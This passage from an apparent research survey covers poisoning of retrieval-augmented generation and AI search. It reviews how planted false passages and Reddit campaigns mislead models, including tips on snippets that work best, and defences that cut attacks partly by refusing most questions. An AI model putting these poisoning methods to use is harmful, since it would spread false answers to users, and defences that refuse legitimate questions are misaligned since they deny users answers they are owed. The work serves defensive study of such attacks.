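Of the attacks in the study, swapping names and dates in an otherwise genuine text most closely resembles an honest mistake, so its results are the most informative about ordinary errors. The four models other than Qwen-Turbo, the weakest, relied on the swapped fact in only 2% to 9% of cases. Their accuracy still fell by 5 to 22 points, partly because they sometimes gave no answer. An agent with several other pages to compare seems much harder to mislead with a bare wrong fact than a model given a single false document, as in *ClashEval*.

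All of this took place in a sandbox, with no commercial search product.

### From false evidence to bad advice

Most of these experiments test only whether a model states a wrong fact or reaches a false conclusion. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) also asked whether false evidence changes the advice a model gives, in *The Facade of Truth*.

GPT-4.1 wrote 4,800 false claims based on real news articles. It then wrote evidence for each claim, such as invented expert statements, and revised the evidence in several rounds to remove anything that conflicted with common knowledge. The tested models rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). The table shows average ratings for the subtlest third of the claims.

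| Model | No evidence | First-draft evidence | Evidence after three revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.39 | 2.27 | 4.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.39 |
| Qwen-Turbo, with reasoning | 2.03 | 2.15 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-Turbo, without reasoning | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.36 |

Careless false evidence slightly lowered GPT-5's rating of false claims, while polished evidence roughly doubled it. GPT-5 ended up more credulous than Llama 3 8B, a much smaller and older model. Step-by-step reasoning also made Qwen-Turbo easier to convince. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models focus on whether the evidence is coherent, and well-made false evidence is.

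Some of this belief may have been reasonable. Human experts judged 89.5% of the evidence credible, and the models could not look anything up. A person who read several consistent reports of a recent event would probably believe them too. The experiment shows how models respond when they have only convincing false evidence, and a search agent could in principle do better.

To measure the effect on advice, the researchers asked 800 questions such as "Do I need to get vaccinated?" with and without the false evidence. The false evidence changed 29% of GPT-5's suggestions and 37.6% of Qwen2.5-72B's. The paper's introduction describes the 29% as cautious advice giving way to riskier advice, but its results section says only that the suggestions changed, often in that direction. The share of GPT-5's advice that became riskier is therefore probably below 29%.

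These percentages also can't be multiplied by a retrieval rate to estimate harm to the public, because the researchers gave the evidence directly to the model and nobody acted on the advice. But the results suggest that a false page can influence a practical decision even when the user didn't ask about the false claim.

### Campaigns against real products

In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary falsely reported that President Donald Trump had died of rabies caught from Vice President JD Vance, who it said had also died of the disease. Dellinger (2026) blames both the AI's poor handling of its sources and a coordinated campaign in the Gizmodo report *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*. Members of the Reddit forum r/poisonai had been spreading the story of Vance's death, hoping AI systems would repeat it. The forum began in January 2026 and had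 46,000 followers by August, according to *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (Gray, 2026).

The false claim almost certainly reached the answer through live search. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644*, the summary cited a fake local news article and an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo said someone had "deliberately tricked" the feature, and it fixed the result. Dellinger reports that the company's AI tools use models from other developers, so DuckDuckGo could hardly have corrected the answer by retraining one.

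Other accounts blur the distinction between training and search. The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident monitor, appears to attribute the error to poisoned training data. Gray says such groups exploit the way language models gather data from Reddit, which could mean either training or search. The forum's members may well hope to influence training too, but the rabies answer isn't evidence that they have succeeded.

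The incident fits the laboratory finding in *DenialRAG* that cheaper models were easier to mislead. Most of the models that Dellinger lists for DuckDuckGo's AI tools are small and cheap, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5.4 nano, but the reports don't make clear which model wrote the rabies answer.

Thomas Germain, a BBC technology columnist, ran a more deliberate test. In early February 2026 he published an invented article on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. The details come from an answer by the chatbot Grok, quoted in a reader's comment below Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026). By 25 February, Grok still named Germain as the reigning champion but also explained that his article was a deliberate fake. Although Schneier's title refers to training data, the answer probably came from live search,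 because the article was only weeks old. It also shows that a system can retrieve a correction along with the hoax, once someone has written one.

Commercial manipulation may be a bigger problem than pranks. After an early version of the study by Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov became public, moderators of a Reddit forum about medical supplements said people were already trying to plant text for AI systems there, and changed the forum's rules. Triedman told 404 Media, in *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, that a snippet of 11 to 15 words can be especially convincing to a model when it closely resembles the query. Nobody seems to have measured how often such attempts succeed.

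False text can also reach AI answers without a campaign behind it. Google's AI summaries once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce, which Zhang and colleagues trace to an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. By the definitions used here, the joke was noise rather than poisoning, because its writer wasn't trying to mislead a search engine.

Reports of the rabies and hot dog cases describe wrong answers but don't mention anyone acting on them. Both claims were absurd or trivial, and easy to check. A false claim about a supplement's safety could do far more harm while attracting much less attention, so the best-known cases probably don't show how much harm false pages can do.

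None of these incidents began with a Wikipedia edit, though false text has stayed on Wikipedia long enough to mislead an AI system. One editor of the Chinese edition wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history, which lasted more than a decade before they were discovered in 2022. Zhang and colleagues mention them as a failure of moderation and don't connect them with any AI answer.

A false answer that began with a Wikipedia edit might be hard to recognise. The answer would cite an ordinary article, and by the time anyone checked, a volunteer might have reverted the edit. An investigator would need to know when the system retrieved the page and compare that time with the article's public edit history.

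## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Some defences stop most attacks in tests, but the strongest do so partly by discarding genuine passages or refusing to answer. Changing how Wikipedia takes its snapshots could keep some bad edits out of future copies, but developers also need protection from false text already in the corpus. A grammar checker flags too much genuine text to provide that protection.

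### Filtering out suspicious passages

A perplexity filter rejects text that a language model finds improbable. For a passage of $n$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right).$$

If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Near-gibberish has a far higher perplexity, but a fluent false sentence doesn't. Suppose someone changes one token, such as a year, in a 130-token passage to one with a tenth of the probability. If the other tokens' probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises by a factor of $10^{1/130} \approx 1.018$, or less than 2%. Perplexity varies much more than that between genuine passages.

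Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested such a filter as one of seven defences in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. On Natural Questions, it lowered PoisonedRAG's success rate only from 62% to 60% and had no effect on CorruptRAG. They attribute this to the variety of text in a large corpus, which makes it hard to find a threshold that separates false passages from genuine ones. The choice of threshold probably matters a great deal, since a perplexity filter caught 78.6% of PoisonedRAG passages in Qian's test, though that filter missed nearly all of the more fluent SilentRetrieval passages.

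Dekel and colleagues describe RAGDefender (2025) as a program that uses lightweight machine learning to compare retrieved passages with one another and remove those that look planted before the reader sees them. The comparison can expose planted passages because several written to support the same false answer tend to resemble one another.

A single false passage can be harder to catch. In tests on HotpotQA with five retrieved passages, RAGDefender lowered the attack success rate from 77% to 32% when two were false. When only one was false, the rate rose from 68% to 70% and accuracy fell from 15% to 10%, so the filter was probably removing useful passages. Similarity can't be the whole explanation, however, because with ten retrieved passages RAGDefender lowered the success rate of a single false one from 66% to 25%.

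Filters based on retrieval scores have the opposite weakness. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested one that measures the gaps between the scores of the retrieved passages and makes the system refuse to answer if the gaps look abnormal. They set it to raise false alarms on about 1% of clean questions. On HotpotQA, it caught 59 of 60 successful attacks that used one planted passage per question, but none of the 96 that used five. A single passage written to match the question has a score that stands out from those of the genuine passages, but five such passages fill the top five results, leaving no genuine scores for comparison. On Natural Questions, the filter caught only 32 of 64 successful attacks even with one planted passage.

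Neither kind of filter is likely to catch an ordinary mistake, which has no near-copies and no unusually high score.

### Training the reader to spot bad passages

Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Why So Gullible?*, trained a reader to recognise altered passages while it learned to answer questions, a method they call Discern and Answer. The reader processes each passage separately and then combines the results. The researchers added a small classifier, called a discriminator, which labels each passage as altered or not. Training minimised the sum of three penalties:

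$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + L_{\text{label}} + L_{\text{contrast}}.$$

Training penalises wrong answers, wrong labels, and failures to score altered passages above genuine ones. The classifier and the reader share the component that processes the passages, so training the classifier also changes the reader's input.

The researchers altered passages by replacing the correct answer with another name, date or number, as Longpre and colleagues had done. With 35% of the passages altered, the training raised exact match on Natural Questions from 30.6% to 36.4%. With no altered passages, the training lowered the score only slightly, from 63.3% to 63.2%.

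The benefit was smaller when GPT-4 wrote the false passages and made the surrounding text fit. With 35% of passages altered, exact match rose by only 1.6 points on Natural Questions (four of the 256 questions tested), but by 12.2 points on TriviaQA.

In one test, a quarter of the passages were altered. The classifier caught 65% of these and wrongly flagged about 1% of the unaltered ones, so about 96% of the passages it flagged were altered. That share depends on how common altered passages are. If the same rates held in a corpus where one passage in a thousand was altered, only about 6% of the flagged passages would be altered.

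Asking a language model to find the altered passages worked badly. GPT-3.5 flagged about half of those GPT-4 had written, but only 18% to 38% of the passages it flagged were altered. Since 15% to 35% of all the passages were altered in those tests, it did little better than flagging at random. With 35% of the answers swapped, giving GPT-3.5 the trained classifier's labels raised its score on Natural Questions from 24.2% to 28.6%, still below the 36.8% it scored with no passages at all. These models are several generations old, and newer ones may do better.

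In *RbFT*, Tu, Su and colleagues (2025) trained the reader on a wider range of faults. They replaced some retrieved passages with ones that were false, irrelevant, or related but unhelpful, then trained two 3-billion-parameter models on two tasks. In one, the model says which passages help and what is wrong with the others. In the other, it has to answer correctly despite the bad passages.

The table shows exact-match scores for the Llama model, averaged over Natural Questions, HotpotQA and TriviaQA. The system retrieved five passages per question from DPR's Wikipedia corpus.

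| Method | Original passages | About 40% false | All false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 43.8% | 32.8% | 9.0% |
| RobustRAG | 32.1% | 24.9% | 10.1% |
| RbFT | 48.4% | 44.2% | 33.8% |

RbFT did best in every column and raised accuracy even with the original passages. When all the passages were false, it scored 33.8%, while the untrained model scored 26.5% with no passages. The researchers had replaced the correct answers in the false passages, so the model can't have found them there.

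Part of RbFT's improvement probably comes from learning the test format rather than from resisting false text. The researchers trained it on 18,000 questions from the same three question sets used for testing, which would also teach it to give short answers that pass an exact-match test. The other methods had no such training. The same small model also wrote the false passages for both training and testing, so RbFT may have learned to recognise that model's style, which a person's mistake in a Wikipedia article would not share.

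### Keeping the passages apart inside the model

A language model normally processes the retrieved passages as one continuous text. Its attention mechanism lets each token draw on every token before it, so a false passage can affect how the model represents a true passage that comes later. Dekel and colleagues block this influence with a method called Sparse Document Attention RAG (SDAG).

The method changes only which tokens can draw on which. A token at position $r$ can use an earlier token at position $c$ if at least one of these conditions holds:

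- $c$ is in the task instructions.
- $r$ and $c$ are in the same passage.
- $r$ is in the question or the answer.

The passages therefore can't affect one another, but the model can still combine them when it writes the answer. In a separate test, the model was less likely to produce the correct answer from its representations of genuine passages when false passages had been able to influence those representations.

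The researchers tested the method on 1,000 Natural Questions items with the 2018 Wikipedia corpus, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and five passages per question. They placed the false passages among the five themselves, so retrieval didn't affect the results. The table also includes a version of Discern and Answer that uses a prompt instead of training.

| Defence | One false passage: ASR | One false passage: accuracy | Two false passages: ASR | Two false passages: accuracy |
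|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 33% | 52% | 25% |
| Discern and Answer, by prompt | 38% | 34% | 47% | 26% |
| RAGDefender | 33% | 28% | 19% | 35% |
| Sparse attention | 17% | 37% | 39% | 23% |
| Sparse attention and RAGDefender | 17% | 31% | 16% | 31% |

Sparse attention more than halved the attack success rate when one passage was false, but accuracy rose by only four points. Dekel and colleagues explain that the model sometimes switched from the attacker's answer to a different wrong one. Results were similar with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, where the attack success rate fell from 39% to 18% and accuracy rose from 42% to 44%.

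RAGDefender did better than sparse attention against two false passages. Using both defences gave the lowest attack success rate, but RAGDefender alone gave more correct answers. The best choice therefore depends on how many false passages a developer expects and whether accuracy or a low attack success rate matters more.

Sparse attention can also lower accuracy when none of the text is false. Given only the passages needed to answer HotpotQA questions, three models scored 3 to 7 percentage points lower with sparse attention than their standard versions did. After brief training on 1,000 examples with sparse attention, all three scored at least as well as the standard versions, and Llama rose from 71% to 92%. But the standard versions had no extra training on HotpotQA, so the comparison doesn't show that sparse attention itself leaves accuracy intact. Developers also need control over the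 model's internal attention, which rules out models that companies offer only as an online service.

### Voting on the answer

RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, has the model answer the question separately from each passage. It then counts the keywords in those answers and has the model write a final answer from the most common keywords. A false passage can therefore spoil the answer drawn from it but not the answers drawn from other passages.

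A simple vote shows how this works. Suppose that the system retrieves five passages about who founded a town, and that Ada is the right answer. (The example is invented, and RobustRAG counts keywords rather than whole answers.)

| Passages retrieved | Votes for Ada | Votes for someone else | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four true, one false | 4 | 1 | Ada |
| Two true, three false | 2 | 3 | Wrong |
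| One true, two repeating an old mistake, two without an answer | 1 | 2 | Wrong |

In the last row, the one accurate passage loses even without an attack. An old snapshot can make the result even more lopsided, because every passage may give the same outdated answer.

The guarantee that gives the method its appeal depends on a limit to how many false passages the attacker can get into the top-k. Let $t$ be the number of votes for the right answer before the attack, and $w$ the number for the most popular wrong one. In the worst case, $f$ planted passages displace $f$ of the right votes and add $f$ wrong ones. The right answer still wins if

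$$t - f > w + f, \quad \text{or} \quad t > w + 2f.$$

If all five passages originally support Ada, the vote still returns Ada with two planted passages but not with three. If only one passage supports Ada, a single planted passage can change the result. The guarantee therefore covers only questions with enough independent support, and only up to the chosen number of planted passages. It also assumes that the model reads each genuine passage correctly.

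Many questions don't have that support. On Natural Questions, Zhang and colleagues found that the top five passages usually included only one that supported the right answer. Questions that need facts from two articles are even harder, because the whole answer may not appear in any single passage.

This helps explain RobustRAG's poor results in the tests by Tu and colleagues, where it lowered exact match from 43.8% to 32.1% even with the original passages. RobustRAG also takes more computation, because the model has to answer once for every passage and then once more.

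### Seven defences against 13 attacks

Zhang and colleagues compared defences under the same conditions, with GPT-4o mini as the reader, five retrieved passages and 100 target questions for each type of attack. The next table gives their results for two attacks on Natural Questions. Without an attack or a defence, the system answered 82% of these questions correctly. In the version of CorruptRAG shown, a language model rewrites the planted text to resemble ordinary knowledge.

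| Defence | What it does | PoisonedRAG: ASR | PoisonedRAG: accuracy | CorruptRAG: ASR | CorruptRAG: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 62% | 27% | 88% | 4% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the question | 62% | 25% | 83% | 4% |
| Perplexity | Removes improbable text | 60% | 27% | 89% | 4% |
| Vector length | Removes passages with unusually long vectors | 61% | 27% | 89% | 4% |
| InstructRAG | Has the model explain how the passages support its answer | 57% | 39% | 62% | 37% |
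| AstuteRAG | Merges the passages with what the model remembers | 58% | 39% | 69% | 23% |
| RobustRAG | Answers from each passage separately | 31% | 43% | 26% | 46% |
| TrustRAG | Removes suspicious groups of passages, then also uses the model's memory | 5% | 68% | 4% | 70% |

TrustRAG is less clearly the best defence than it appears, because its records show that it often removed all five passages, even when none of them was false. The model then had to answer from memory, without the benefit of retrieval.

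One failed attack gives a better idea of how much accuracy the defences lose. In the main tests, an attack called Phantom never got its planted text retrieved, so the defences were effectively working on clean passages. Accuracy with TrustRAG was 82% on Natural Questions, compared with 99% without a defence, and 59% on HotpotQA, compared with 97%. These gaps may be somewhat too large, because the researchers had left out questions to which the undefended system replied "I don't know". RobustRAG gave that reply to 14% of the same questions from Natural Questions and 13% of those from HotpotQA, even though no planted text was retrieved.

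Adding correct text to the corpus also helped. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write extra passages supporting the right answer to each target question. Adding five per question lowered PoisonedRAG's success rate from 62% to 11%, and adding 30 lowered it to 3%. CorruptRAG's success rate fell from 88% to 50% with five passages and to 20% with 30. This isn't a practical defence by itself, because a developer would need to know the questions and answers in advance, and each added passage began with the target question to make it easy to retrieve. But the results suggest that facts stated in several articles are harder to attack than facts stated in one.

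### Tracing the answer to its source

If an attack gets through, the developer has to find the responsible passages before removing them. The simplest method is to take passages away and see whether the answer changes. Dahal and Xiong did this for 90 questions from Natural Questions where five planted passages per question had introduced the attacker's answer. Removing all the planted passages made that answer disappear in 87 cases.

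Removing passages one at a time could miss the cause of a wrong answer, because if several make the same claim, taking one away may change nothing. An investigator therefore also needs to test each passage alone. For 91 of the 92 replies that contained the attacker's answer, a single planted passage was enough to produce it.

Other methods try to find an attack before anyone has noticed a wrong answer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, describe TRACE, which looks for the same influential words in several retrieved passages. It measures how strongly each token affects the probability that the model will write "Yes, the answer is:". If $x_i$ is the vector for token $i$ and $y$ is that phrase, the influence is

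$$\left\lVert \nabla_{x_i} \ln P(y \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) \right\rVert_2.$$

A large value means a small change to the token's vector would greatly change the probability. TRACE takes the five most influential tokens in each passage, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question. Words or phrases that recur in enough passages become candidates for the planted answer. TRACE then repeats the measurement with each candidate in place of the opening phrase, and raises an alert if influential words still recur.

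With settings that balanced missed attacks against false alarms, TRACE detected 88.1% of poisoned sets of passages and wrongly flagged 13.2% of clean ones, averaged over three small models. It also identified at least part of the planted answer in 81.0% of the attacks. At these rates, if one question in a thousand were attacked, TRACE would raise about 150 false alarms for every attack it caught. Chen and colleagues recommend it only as a first check before a closer investigation.

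TRACE detects agreement between passages, whether or not they are true, so it can raise false alarms when genuine passages agree. It did so 39.2% of the time in a test of 17 questions for which at least three genuine passages supported the right answer. Chen and colleagues tested it with five planted passages per question and say they haven't validated it against attacks that use only one. An isolated factual error in one Wikipedia article wouldn't produce the pattern TRACE looks for either.

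RAGForensics starts from an answer that someone already suspects and asks a language model which passages support it. RAGOrigin, a later method from 2026, also traces misleading answers to texts in the corpus. These tools can show where a claim came from, but someone still has to check whether it is true.

### Can the attack success rate measure a defence?

A system that refuses every question has an attack success rate of zero. This invented example shows how two defences might handle 100 questions that an attacker has targeted. The last column shows how many of those questions the system answers correctly with a clean corpus.

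| | Right answer | Attacker's answer | Another wrong answer | No answer | Right with a clean corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 35 | 50 | 15 | 0 | 80 |
| Defence A | 15 | 5 | 5 | 75 | 20 |
| Defence B | 65 | 20 | 15 | 0 | 78 |

Attacks succeed 5% of the time against Defence A and 20% of the time against Defence B. On the targeted questions, A also gives fewer wrong answers (10 instead of 35), but B gives 50 more correct ones. If a refusal does neither good nor harm, A is better on these questions only when a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as a correct answer does good. A is much worse on questions that aren't under attack.

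*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis, tested something close to Defence A on a system that answers questions about UK building regulations. It tried seven combinations of three defences, and six met the target for the attack success rate. Every combination that checked the answer against its cited evidence met it by refusing 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions, and accuracy on clean questions fell by up to 74 percentage points. The check never found a contradiction and only reported that it could not confirm the answer.

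Another defence blocked passages from documents that weren't on an approved list, with no measurable loss of accuracy. It would be much less useful for a Wikipedia corpus, where false sentences come from the same approved source as everything else.

A defence can also put the attacker's answer into replies that didn't contain it before. Dahal and Xiong ran each question four times, with clean and poisoned passages and with and without the defence. This let them count the attacks a defence prevented and the ones it introduced. The fall in the number of successful attacks is the difference between them:

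$$\text{net reduction} = \text{prevented} - \text{introduced}.$$

One test of the TrustRAG defence used 100 HotpotQA questions, one planted passage per question and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Without a defence, 60 replies contained the attacker's answer. TrustRAG removed it from 20 of those replies but introduced it into 20 that had not contained it, so the total stayed at 60. Counting only the prevented attacks would make TrustRAG appear to stop a third of the attacks that succeeded without it.

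However, most of the introduced attacks were not real. The researchers read all 40 replies that had changed and confirmed 16 of the preventions but only 6 of the introductions. In the other 14 introductions, the reply mentioned the attacker's answer but questioned or rejected the false passage. TrustRAG tends to write long explanations, which can more easily mention an answer without endorsing it. This may also be why it raised the number of replies containing the attacker's answer from 17 to 29 when no passages were planted.

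Dahal and Xiong then had GPT-4o mini judge whether each reply endorsed the attacker's answer. The table compares the two ways of scoring the same replies, with one planted passage per question. The versions of RobustRAG and TrustRAG are the researchers' own adaptations. The last row is for a prompt that tells the model to be careful with unreliable evidence.

| Defence | HotpotQA: mentions it | HotpotQA: endorses it | Natural Questions: mentions it | Natural Questions: endorses it |
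|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 35 | 64 | 42 |
| RobustRAG | 60 | 34 | 42 | 20 |
| TrustRAG | 60 | 11 | 46 | 7 |
| Warning in the prompt | 72 | 61 | 70 | 55 |

On Natural Questions, RobustRAG does slightly better than TrustRAG if a mention counts as a success, and much worse if only an endorsement does. The judge was unsure about 9 to 13 replies in each group of 100, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the gap is too large to come from those cases alone.

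The warning made the model endorse the attacker's answer more often. But in Jeripity Venkata's experiment, telling newer models to use their own knowledge and warning them about errors greatly reduced how often most of them repeated a false sentence. The two experiments used different prompts and models, so developers can't assume a warning will work on their own system without testing it.

Small software details can matter as much as the defence. An early version of Dahal and Xiong's program saved only the first line of each final reply from RobustRAG. With five planted passages per HotpotQA question, only 26 replies appeared to contain the attacker's answer. When the researchers recovered the full replies, they found it in 91.

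Even the endorsement score leaves it unclear how much TrustRAG reduces accuracy on clean questions. Dahal and Xiong gave TrustRAG 200 clean questions from HotpotQA, and the judge could not classify 147 of the replies as correct or incorrect.
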